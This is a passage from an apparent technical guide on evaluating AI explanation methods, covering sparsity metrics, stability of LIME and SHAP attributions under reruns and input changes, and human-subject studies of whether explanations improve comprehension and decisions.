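The count and the Gini index can lead to different conclusions on the same data. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of language models were equally sparse for sentences about men and women, using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. The Gini index showed a significant difference in 70% of runs and the count in 49.5%. For plain gradients on BERT, in the version of the task that asks for the gender of a sentence's subject, the Gini index showed a difference in all five runs and the count in none. This may be because almost every word exceeded the threshold, which would make the count simply reflect the length of the sentence.

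### Pixels and regions

LATEC, the computer vision suite, includes three complexity metrics: the Gini index, entropy and one that Klein and colleagues call effective complexity. The third only counts the values in a heatmap that exceed a threshold, unlike the original metric of that name, so none of the three requires running the model. These are the explainers' average ranks across the three metrics, where 1 is the sparsest:

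| Explainer | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| LIME | 6.7 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0 | 11.3 | not tested |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Expected gradients | 17.0 | 7.0 | 10.3 |

On images, all three metrics rank LRP first and expected gradients last. The volume results are less reliable. One metric ranks 13 of the 17 explainers in exactly the reverse of the paper's listing order, which again suggests tied scores.

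Klein and colleagues question the image results because Grad-CAM and most of the attention methods ranked as complex, although their heatmaps look more compact and less noisy than those of the other methods. They trace the problem to the metrics, which treat every pixel independently and ignore its location.

For example, in an image of 100 pixels, one explanation might highlight a solid block of 25 pixels and another ten isolated pixels, with equal weights within each explanation. The block has a Gini index of 0.75 and an entropy of 3.22, while the scattered pixels have 0.90 and 2.30. The scattered pixels score as simpler on all three metrics, but a person sees one patch in the first image and ten dots in the second. Scattering the block's 25 pixels across the image wouldn't change its scores. Counting connected regions would reverse the ranking, because the block is one region and the isolated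 pixels are ten.

The close agreement between the three metrics is weak evidence that they are right, since all three fail to capture the same thing. Klein and colleagues advise caution in using the scores to measure how easily people understand an image explanation, and recommend developing new metrics or returning to careful user studies.

### Whether shorter explanations help people

Sparsity metrics rest on the premise that sparser attributions are more informative because they reduce cognitive load, the mental effort of taking them in (*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, 2024). This is plausible, but the formulas don't test it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy, though convenient to compute, may not match how people think about complexity.

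Dai and colleagues cite two relevant studies with human participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes, possibly because of information overload. If so, showing less might help, but the finding concerns models that are meant to be understandable in themselves and may not carry over to post-hoc explanations. Lage and colleagues used experiments with people to design the penalties that some explanation algorithms apply. Such experiments are a better basis for a sparsity metric than intuition, although a penalty that suits one task may not suit another.

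Shorter explanations also leave out information that people may need. Suppose someone knows the average score and uses explanation A to predict the next applicant's score. If the explanation shows only the missed payment, the typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.15, even with perfect arithmetic. Adding high debt reduces the error to 0.05, and adding the new job as well reduces it to zero. But three reasons take longer to read than one, and people may make mistakes in combining them. The best length is the point where more information stops being worth the extra effort, which can't be calculated from the attributions alone.

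A benchmark suite can test how sparsity affects comprehension by cutting the same explanation to different lengths and measuring how well people predict the model's output with each version. Until a lender has such results for its own readers, it should report sparsity as a description of the explanation, not as evidence of comprehension. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez similarly propose using their metrics to help researchers choose a few explanations to test with people.

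### Fidelity at each length

Rewarding sparsity separately is also a problem because the user can often choose the explanation's length. LIME lets the user cap the number of features, and anyone can cut a SHAP explanation to its five largest attributions. The resulting count of five reflects the user's choice much more than any property of the explainer.

Rewarding sparsity can also reward explanations that leave out important features. In LATEC, LRP ranked first for sparsity on images, but its median rank for fidelity was 14th of 17. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the way it tends to credit very few pixels and miss important ones. A model may use more features for some people than for others. Dai and colleagues found significant differences in sparsity between demographic groups in 11 of 36 combinations of explainer, model and dataset. They don't consider such differences unfair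 in themselves, and warn that forcing explanations to be equally sparse could make them less faithful.

It is more informative to measure fidelity at each length and plot the results as a curve. The table below does this for the refused applicant, using the average error in the model's score when only the top-ranked flags are fixed:

| Flags shown | A | B | C | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
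| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C, which had the best score on the Gini index, is worse than a random order until all four flags are shown. B is worse than random with one or two flags but matches A with three. A lender whose letters give two reasons needs only the second row.

Effective complexity is the point where each curve falls below the tolerance, so it depends on the tolerance the builder picks. At a tolerance of 0.1, A needs two flags and B needs three, but at 0.05 both need three. Reporting the full curve makes it unnecessary to choose a tolerance.

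Explainers can be compared by finding the most faithful one at each explanation length. This has a precedent in work on models simple enough to understand directly. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes finding the best-performing model at each level of interpretability as a fundamental problem in that field. For a linear model, interpretability can be measured by the number of non-zero coefficients. Chalasani and colleagues similarly plot accuracy against the Gini index to compare ways of training a model.

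To compare domains, a suite can plot the normalised score from the removal tests against the number of features or regions shown.

Shortened explanations should also include the total attribution of the features they omit. If A shows only two reasons, a line reading "all other factors: 0.1" keeps the total correct. This line can still mislead when omitted attributions cancel out. Two features with attributions of +3 and −3 would add nothing to it, although changing either one could change the score a lot. A suite can catch such cases by also reporting the largest omitted attribution.

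## Measuring stability when the same question is asked again

A lender whose refusal letters give two reasons needs those reasons to stay the same if it runs the explainer again. "Stability" in a benchmark table may refer to this or to three other tests:

| What changes | What stays the same | Why the explanation may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Applicant and model | Sampling noise in the explainer |
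| The applicant's file, slightly | Model | Sampling noise, an oversensitive explainer, or a real change in how the model treats the applicant |
| The model, after retraining | Applicant and training data | Sampling noise, or a new model that relies on different features |
| The wording of a request to a language model, or nothing at all | The meaning of the request | Random choice of words, sensitivity to phrasing, or a different answer to explain |

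Changing only the random seed is the cleanest test of stability because the correct explanation stays the same. The other tests may change which explanation is correct.

### Comparing repeated runs

Dai and colleagues measure inconsistency as the average distance between one explanation and $m$ reruns with new seeds:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert e_0 - e_j \rVert_1$$

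Here $e_0$ is the first explanation, $e_j$ is the explanation from seed $j$, and the distance adds up the absolute differences between attributions. The test uses five reruns.

A lender may care more about whether the top reasons change. The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

Suppose explainers A and B involve random sampling, and the lender runs each explainer three times on the refused applicant with all four flags:

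| Explainer | Top two flags in each run | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| A | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} | 0.56 |
| B | {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} | 0.33 |
| C | The same pair every time | 1 |

A's three comparisons give 1/3, 1 and 1/3. All of B's give 1/3. C is the constant explainer, so it never varies.

B's score is slightly below 0.39, the average for an explainer that picks two of the four flags at random, so its partial overlap isn't evidence of stability. Correcting for chance, as in the top-five test, lowers A's score to 0.27 and makes B's slightly negative. Some suites report the share of top features in common instead of the Jaccard index. The two measures aren't interchangeable, since A would score 0.67 on the same three runs.

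Comparing the attributions themselves can reveal other differences. Suppose A's three runs were (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0), (0.5, 0.15, 0.25, 0) and (0.45, 0.3, 0.15, 0). Dai and colleagues' formula gives 0.20 if the first run is the reference and 0.30 if the second is. Averaging over all three pairs gives 0.23, which doesn't depend on the choice of reference. Dividing by the total attribution of 0.9 then makes the result comparable with results from models that have larger or smaller outputs.

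*Statistical Stability Indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) uses two separate indices. One measures whether repeated runs of LIME select the same features, and the other measures whether the confidence intervals of the coefficients overlap.

Dai and colleagues tested six explainers on three tabular datasets, using a logistic regression and a neural network for each. Only MAPLE, which fits local linear models with the help of decision trees, was often noticeably inconsistent. They found a significant difference in consistency between demographic groups in 1 of 36 combinations, compared with about two expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

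Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of attributions, can hide a complete change in their order. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −1. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, found a similar gap on a table of wine measurements with 11 features. They reran each explainer on the same input with new seeds:

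| Explainer | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| SHAP | 0.964 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.947 | 0.128 |

SHAP looks highly repeatable by one measure and random by the other. Its attributions had an average entropy of 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.398 for 11 features, so the features received almost equal attributions. Vectors of nearly equal positive numbers always point in almost the same direction, whatever order the numbers are in.

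These figures don't show how repeatable ordinary SHAP and LIME explanations are. Schiller and colleagues were explaining the model's uncertainty, which they estimated by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the explanations varied. Switching off parts of the network adds its own randomness, and the method isn't valid for explainers that sample. They included SHAP and LIME partly to check that the metrics would score them poorly. The rank correlation did, but the cosine similarity did not.

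### Why LIME and SHAP vary

Sampled SHAP estimates an average from a limited number of random draws. For the second lender's model, where either flag is enough, a simple sampling method puts the flags in random order and credits whichever comes first. Each flag therefore gets 1 in about half of the orders and 0 in the rest, a standard deviation of 0.5. After $m$ random orders, the standard error of its attribution is

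$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many orders. The first lender's model has no interactions, so each flag contributes the same amount in every order, and a single order gives the exact answer if the baseline is fixed. The same number of orders can be more than enough for one model and far too few for another.

Whether this noise changes a refusal letter depends on how close the competing reasons are. Suppose two features in a 20-feature model have true attributions of 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 per order and independent errors:

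| Random orders | Approximate model queries | Standard error | Chance that the two features swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 24% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.025 | 8% |
| 1,600 | 32,000 | 0.0125 | 0.2% |

If two features are equally important, more queries won't produce a reliable order between them. The second lender's two flags should both be assigned 0.5, so either can come first by a tiny margin however long the explainer runs. A benchmark suite should treat attributions within the margin of error as tied, or it will penalise an explainer for failing to rank equal features.

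LIME can converge slowly. *GLIME* (2023) reports two LIME explanations of the same image with a Jaccard index of only 0.38, even though each used 16,384 samples. The paper attributes this to the small weights LIME gives most samples, which let the penalty on large coefficients dominate the fit.

Unequal weights also reduce the information in the samples. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 10 of 1,000 samples have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.001, the effective size is about 12, so the lender's 1,000 model queries give only the precision of about 12 equally weighted ones. One version of GLIME avoids this by building the weights into the choice of samples, and it had a Jaccard index of 1.00 on the same image.

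Fixing the seed makes any explainer perfectly repeatable without making it more accurate. If A's first seed gives a missed payment and high debt as the reasons, fixing that seed makes every letter to this applicant give those reasons, even though another seed would have given a missed payment and a new job. Fixing seeds is sensible for reproducing a published result, but a suite has to vary them to measure re-query stability.

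Comparisons between explainers should also give each one the same number of model queries. In Agarwal and colleagues' settings for OpenXAI, LIME gets 1,000 samples per explanation and SHAP gets 500, so if LIME were more stable, the extra samples might be the reason. A suite can address this by plotting stability against the number of model queries, such as 100, 500, 2,000 and 10,000. It should count actual calls to the model, because a "sample" can mean a single altered input in one program and a whole ordering of the features in another. It should count gradient calculations separately, since they take more computation than ordinary predictions.

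Testing stability adds to the computation required. Ten runs for each of 200 applicants, at 1,000 queries per run, require two million queries for one explainer and one model. That is easy for a small credit model but demanding for a large neural network. The ten runs give 45 pairs to compare per applicant. The suite should report results for the applicants with the least stable explanations as well as the average, because an explainer that is perfectly stable for 90% of applicants and random for the rest could still have a good average.

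### Slightly changed inputs

The main metrics of perturbation stability differ in how they compare the explanation of an input $x$ with those of nearby inputs $x'$:

- **Average instability**, which Dai and colleagues use, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the distance between the explanations.
- **Max-sensitivity** takes the largest change within a chosen radius $r$: $\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert e(x') - e(x) \rVert$.
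- **The local Lipschitz estimate** divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio: $\max_{x'} \lVert e(x') - e(x) \rVert / \lVert x' - x \rVert$.

OpenXAI uses relative versions of the ratio, so that the units of the input and the explanation cancel. Relative input stability (RIS) is

$$RIS = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert e(x) \rVert}\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

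and relative output stability (ROS) replaces the input with the model's output:

$$ROS = \frac{\lVert f(x) \rVert}{\lVert e(x) \rVert}\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert}$$

Lower scores mean more stability. Both metrics include only altered inputs that the model puts in the same class as the original. A third version uses the activations inside a neural network instead of the output.

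An explainer can get a worse score on these metrics without making any errors. Suppose the first lender's flags can take intermediate values, so that 0.9 might represent a payment that was almost entirely missed. These are the scores of two correct explainers and the constant one for the applicant with all four flags:

| Metric | Plain gradients | Exact SHAP, baseline of zero | C |
|---|---|---|---|
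| Average instability, noise of 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Max-sensitivity, radius of 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RIS | 0 | 1.69 | 0 |
| ROS | 0 | No upper limit | 0 |

The gradients of a linear model are the same everywhere, whereas correct SHAP values change with the applicant's file.

SHAP's ROS has no upper limit because changes to the file can cancel out. Lowering the missed-payment value by 0.03 and raising the debt value by 0.05 changes their attributions by −0.015 and +0.015 but leaves the score at 0.9, so the denominator is zero. Software can set a minimum denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the result will then depend on that minimum and on how close the random alterations come to cancelling out.

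Schiller and colleagues use an earlier version of RIS, which divides the change in each feature's attribution by that feature's original attribution. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 therefore changes by 200%, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.51 changes by 2%. This version is undefined for explanation A because the telephone's attribution is zero.

In the wine results, the standard deviation of RIS across inputs was about nine times its average. A few extreme values can dominate such an average, so the median is a safer summary. The ranking of explainers by RIS also varied a lot from one input to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.76 for the rank-based repeatability test. SHAP had the best RIS of the five explainers, even though rerunning it put the features in an essentially random order.

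### When seed noise gets into the ratio

A stability ratio divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so a small input change magnifies any noise in the explanation. If the correct explanation hasn't changed but two runs differ by 0.05 because of random sampling, an input change of 0.01 gives a ratio of 5. Halving the input change to 0.005 doubles the ratio to 10, even though the explainer is no less stable.

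OpenXAI's results on German Credit show how large this effect may be. Agarwal and colleagues have published two sets of log RIS scores for logistic regressions on this dataset. The older set appears to alter the inputs with the software's default noise of 0.05. The newer set uses noise of 0.00001, which is 5,000 times smaller.

| Explainer | Older log RIS | Newer log RIS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
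| Integrated gradients | −2.00 | −0.78 | 1.22 |
| Plain gradients | −1.38 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| LIME | −0.70 | 9.59 | 10.29 |
| SHAP | −0.23 | 10.01 | 10.24 |
| SmoothGrad | −4.78 | 8.87 | 13.65 |
| Random | 6.27 | 12.84 | 6.57 |

If sampling noise caused all of the change in an explanation, making the input change 5,000 times smaller would raise the natural logarithm of the ratio by 8.5. The logarithm rose by 6.6 to 13.7 for the four explainers that use random numbers, and by less than 1.4 for the two that don't. The increases for the first group don't match 8.5 exactly, and the RIS formula, the models and some explainer settings also changed between the two sets. But the gap between the two groups is hard to explain without sampling noise.

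SmoothGrad provides the clearest evidence. The gradients of a logistic regression change smoothly, so averaging them over noisy inputs should give explanations about as stable as plain gradients. SmoothGrad was the most stable explainer in the older results. In the newer results, its ratio is more than 7,000 times that of plain gradients.

OpenXAI's seed handling supports this reading. Agarwal and colleagues set the seed to 0 for every explainer, but they don't specify whether the software resets it before explaining each altered input. If it did, the random explainer would return the same weights every time and have a ratio of zero. Its log RIS of 12.84 suggests that the software keeps drawing new random numbers.

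On this reading, the newer scores are closer to a measure of re-query stability than of perturbation stability. All the explainers faced input changes of the same size, so their ratios can be compared with the random explainer's. SHAP's ratio of about 22,000 is about 6% of the random explainer's, LIME's is about 4% and SmoothGrad's is about 2%. The ratios are large because they divide a modest amount of sampling noise by a tiny change in the input.

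The logarithms can also be misread. A logarithm of zero means a ratio of 1, so SmoothGrad's −4.78, a ratio of 0.008, is far better than SHAP's −0.23. The older table marks SHAP's score as the best because it is closest to zero.

A suite can separate the two kinds of stability with a few extra runs:

1. Explain the original input twice with different seeds, and record the distance between the explanations. This is the noise floor.
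2. Explain the original and altered inputs with the same seed, so that both use the same random draws and most of the noise cancels.
3. Repeat the comparison with input changes of several sizes. If halving the change doubles the ratio, the ratio is measuring noise.

### When an explanation should change

Dai and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who observed unstable explanations even when the model was stable. Those explanations can't all be right. But a model's behaviour can also change abruptly, and a faithful explanation must then change with it.

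Suppose a third lender's score is the larger of two risk measures, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. The gradient assigns all the importance to the first measure for an applicant with values of 0.51 and 0.50, and to the second for an applicant with 0.50 and 0.51. Both applicants score 0.51 and both explanations are correct, yet the local Lipschitz estimate is at least 100. An explainer that gave each measure half the credit in both cases would look much more stable, but it would hide the fact that a small increase raises an applicant's score only if it is in the larger measure.

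Neural networks often contain sharp changes like this one. Dai and colleagues found five significant differences in perturbation stability between demographic groups, four of which occurred with neural networks. They suggest that a difference in explanation stability may indicate a problem with the model. The lender would then need to examine the model before attributing the difference to the explainer.

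Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved a more general conflict between recourse and robustness in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust*. An explanation provides recourse if a person can use it to change a decision by making a limited change to their own situation. It is robust if small changes to the input can't change it abruptly.

A one-feature example shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose a lender approves loans below £10,000 under one scheme and above £20,000 under another, and an applicant can change the amount requested by up to £6,000. Someone who asks for £11,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so the attribution has to point down. Someone who asks for £19,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so it has to point up. If the attribution changes gradually between these amounts, it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point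 gets no direction, even though everyone in this range could get a loan by changing the amount. The explainer can avoid this only if its attribution jumps from pointing down to pointing up.

The proof means that no single attribution method can be both robust and useful for recourse on every model, but the two aims are compatible on some models. In the first lender's linear model, for example, the gradients never change and always show which flags to remove. Where the aims conflict, an explanation could list both options, "ask for less" and "ask for more", instead of compressing them into one number.

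A benchmark builder can avoid penalizing correct changes in explanations by using a handmade model with known ground-truth explanations. The builder calculates how much the ground-truth explanation changes between two inputs and compares this with how much the explainer's output changes. The explainer scores worse if its output changes too little or too much, so the test also penalizes an explainer that gives the same output for every input.

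### Retrained models

Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, and each version might give the same applicant different reasons. To test this, a suite can train ten models with the same settings and different seeds, then explain the same applicants with each one. It should compare explanations only where the models give nearly the same score, because a different score needs a different explanation.

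Explanations of two models with matching predictions may differ for good reasons. Suppose late fees and missed payments always occur together in the training data. One model might give a missed payment a weight of 0.5 and late fees no weight, while another might give each of them 0.25. Both models would give every past applicant the same score, but they would score a new applicant with a missed payment and no late fee differently. An explainer that gave the same explanation for both models would be wrong about at least one.

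Schiller and colleagues define consistency partly as requiring that models with identical outputs get identical explanations, whatever their internal structure. This is reasonable for models that agree on all possible inputs, but a lender can usually check only whether they agree on the available data, which is a weaker condition.

The suite also has to subtract the explainer's own noise from the differences it measures between retrained models. Suppose two runs on the same model differ by 0.10 and runs on retrained models differ by 0.12, measured as root-mean-square distances. Independent sources of variation add in squares, so retraining accounts for $\sqrt{0.12^2 - 0.10^2} \approx 0.07$. Most of the apparent effect of retraining is sampling noise. The rest comes from the training process, so changing the explainer won't remove it.

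### Explanations written by language models

A language model that explains its own answer usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so repeating a request can change the explanation, the answer, or both. A benchmark suite should therefore report how often the answer changes, and compare explanations only between runs that gave the same answer.

Text similarity isn't enough to measure stability. "She was refused because she missed a payment" and "She was refused although she never missed a payment" share most of their words but give opposite accounts. It is better to have people, or a second model that people have checked, list the reasons in each explanation and the direction of each. The suite can then calculate the Jaccard index as it would for top features, counting a reason as shared only if its direction matches.

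Measuring how rewording a request affects stability requires two sets of runs. One repeats the original wording, and the other uses paraphrases that independent readers have judged to have the same meaning. If the average Jaccard index is 0.80 for repeats and 0.60 for paraphrases, the wording accounts for a drop of 0.20. Without the repeats, the whole 0.40 shortfall from 1 would look like sensitivity to wording.

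Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose words. At zero, the model chooses the most likely word each time, which removes most of the variation between repeats. Like a fixed seed, this makes one explanation reproducible but doesn't show that other reasonable runs would agree with it. The suite should test the temperature people will use and record the exact model version, since a provider may update the model between runs.

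Repeating the same reasons is also no evidence that they are the real ones. A language model that attributes every refusal to "credit history" would score perfectly on both repeated and reworded requests. The suite can check for this by making the same requests about applicants who were refused for different reasons. If the explanations for those applicants are as similar as those from repeated runs for one applicant, they contain no information about the individual case.

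## Testing comprehension with people

To measure comprehension, the lender has to show people an explanation, give them a task with right and wrong answers, and compare their results with those of people who saw no explanation.

### What each task proves

Suppose participants have read explanations of the first lender's model, which refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. The lender could set them any of these tasks:

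| Task | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the score of an applicant with high debt and a new job (0.4) | They can anticipate the model's output |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predict her score once she has paid off the debt (0.1) | They know what a particular change would do |
| Stating the rule | Say which flags count, and which counts most | They can put the model's reasoning into words |
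| Spotting a fault | Notice that another model penalises people for applying by telephone | They can tell when not to rely on a model |
| Making a real decision | Approve or refuse loans with the model's help | The explanation improves their work |

People can predict a model's decisions without being able to describe its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to predict a simulated classifier's decisions and then describe its rule. Among those who saw accurate explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, but only 12 of them described the rule correctly.

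Researchers disagree about how much forward simulation matters. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out that people at work rarely have to predict a model's output. They doubt that this skill is either necessary or sufficient for good decisions. Baer and colleagues regard it as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict a simple model in a controlled test is unlikely to help them in practice. There are exceptions, such as a fraud analyst who uses an explanation only to find a suspicious delivery address and has no idea what score the model would give. A suite therefore needs a simulation task if it claims to measure comprehension, and a decision task as well if it claims that explanations are useful.

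For a loan applicant, who already knows the decision, counterfactual simulation is the closest match to real life.

### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation test on film reviews and on the Adult Income table. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The forward test had four stages:

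1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and had to predict the model's output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

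Besides LIME, the experiment included Anchor, which finds a rule that almost always leads to the same prediction, and a decision-boundary method, which shows a series of edits that would reverse it. A prototype model compared each input with a typical training example, and a composite explanation combined all four. Accuracy without explanations averaged 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on the table. These are the changes in percentage points once participants had explanations, with both tests combined:

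| Explainer | Film reviews | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The margins of error were between 9 and 13 points, so only LIME's gain on tabular data was distinguishable from zero. Its p-value of 0.014 misses the 0.005 threshold that the usual Bonferroni correction sets for ten comparisons. If none of the explainers had any effect, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

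The results also depended on the type of test. Prototype explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 points on counterfactual simulation but lowered it by 2.6 on forward simulation, a drop well within the margin of error. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input.

The study attributes any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations, but participants also saw every example twice. A control group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice alone helped. The effect of practice was probably small, since several of the changes between rounds are close to zero.

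### Catching the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half could see the model's coefficients and half could not. The two models made the same predictions on the apartments used to compare the groups, so only the presentation differed.

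The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each apartment, the others guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, and those who saw eight coefficients were the worst on average. People who saw the simple model's coefficients didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people followed the eight-feature model when its coefficients were hidden. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

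The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the coefficients were the model itself and therefore explained it with perfect fidelity.

In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients probably distracted people from the odd floor plan. A lender that wants staff to catch mistakes may gain more from flagging unusual applicants than from explaining every score.

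Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested error detection on images, with 50 participants in each of 19 studies. Three of the four methods they tested are models designed to be interpretable, and the fourth is the post-hoc explainer Grad-CAM. In an agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In a distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class, and they also had to say which one the model had chosen. These are the results for Grad-CAM on photographs of birds:

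| Response | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Chose the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Chose the model's class out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% |

Participants could partly predict the model's choices but could not tell when it had made a mistake. They believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. When the model was wrong, they identified the class it had chosen more than half the time, but they found the correct class about as often as expected from guessing (25%).

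*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which they give inconsistently, and for hiding the similarity values that prototype models use to reach a prediction. These objections apply mainly to the prototype models and less to the Grad-CAM results.

### Decisions by professionals

The fraud study in *How can I choose an explainer?* had three professional analysts review real card transactions that a deployed model had found hard to classify. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. About half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in normal operation. The last column below recalculates accuracy at the normal rate, assuming that the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds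 and blocked the same share of legitimate transactions:

| Information shown | Average time | Reported accuracy | Accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 59.5 s | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 44.6 s | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 50.3 s | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| With SHAP | 45.7 s | 59.7% | 79.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 43.0 s | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| Approve everything | none | 50% | 85.0% |

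The study's main finding was that analysts were most accurate with the data alone. At the normal fraud rate, however, they are more accurate with any of the three explainers than with the data alone, and approving every transaction without looking would be more accurate still, so accuracy is a poor measure of this job. The differences between the explainers and the score alone weren't statistically significant, and all the analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The evidence that LIME improved agreement among the analysts is also weak, because the published percentages are consistent with only 13 shared transactions per explainer.

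Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts, the normal fraud rate and 500 transactions in each condition. They replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

$$PDR = \frac{\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{approved fraud}} \alpha\, v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

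Here $v_i$ is the value of a transaction, $\beta$ is the chance that blocking it loses the sale, and $\delta$ is the chance that blocking it loses the customer's future business, which is worth $\lambda$ times the sale. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs $\alpha$ times its value.

Suppose two analysts review the same ten orders. Nine are legitimate and worth $2,000 in total, and one is a $1,000 fraud. Let $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. The first analyst's only mistake is to block a legitimate $20 order, and the second's is to approve the fraud. Both are 90% accurate, but the first has a regret of 0.5% and the second has a regret of 75%.

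Amarasinghe and colleagues used this measure and found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter improved decisions beyond what the model's score already provided. They also included random and irrelevant explanations as controls. If analysts had done better with random explanations, it might have been because any extra information made them look more carefully.

A newer experiment, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), covers more domains. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, using five datasets: maternal health, German Credit, HELOC, Adult Income and real payment fraud. Each participant saw some cases without explanations and others with explanations from different versions of SHAP. None of the eight versions improved accuracy, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Oliveira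 e Silva and colleagues see this as a warning of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Greater confidence alone doesn't prove that people accepted more of the model's mistakes, but a suite can check this by reporting how often people agree with the model when it is wrong.

### Why ratings aren't enough

Asking people whether an explanation is clear, satisfying or trustworthy is easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor guide to comprehension. Hase and Bansal had participants rate on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the Adult Income dataset, composite explanations had the second-highest rating, 5.1, but improved participants' accuracy by only 0.3 points. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, so the ratings could be mildly informative or useless.

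People also overestimate how well they have done. In *HIVE*, participants rated their own understanding at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 once they saw their scores. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in the simple model with visible coefficients than in the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed both equally closely.

Ratings can still be useful for things people can observe about themselves. The fraud analysts gave LIME the lowest marks for helping them decide faster, and it was in fact the slowest of the three explainers. A suite can collect ratings to find out whether people would want to use an explanation, but it should report them separately from comprehension.

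### Running the experiment

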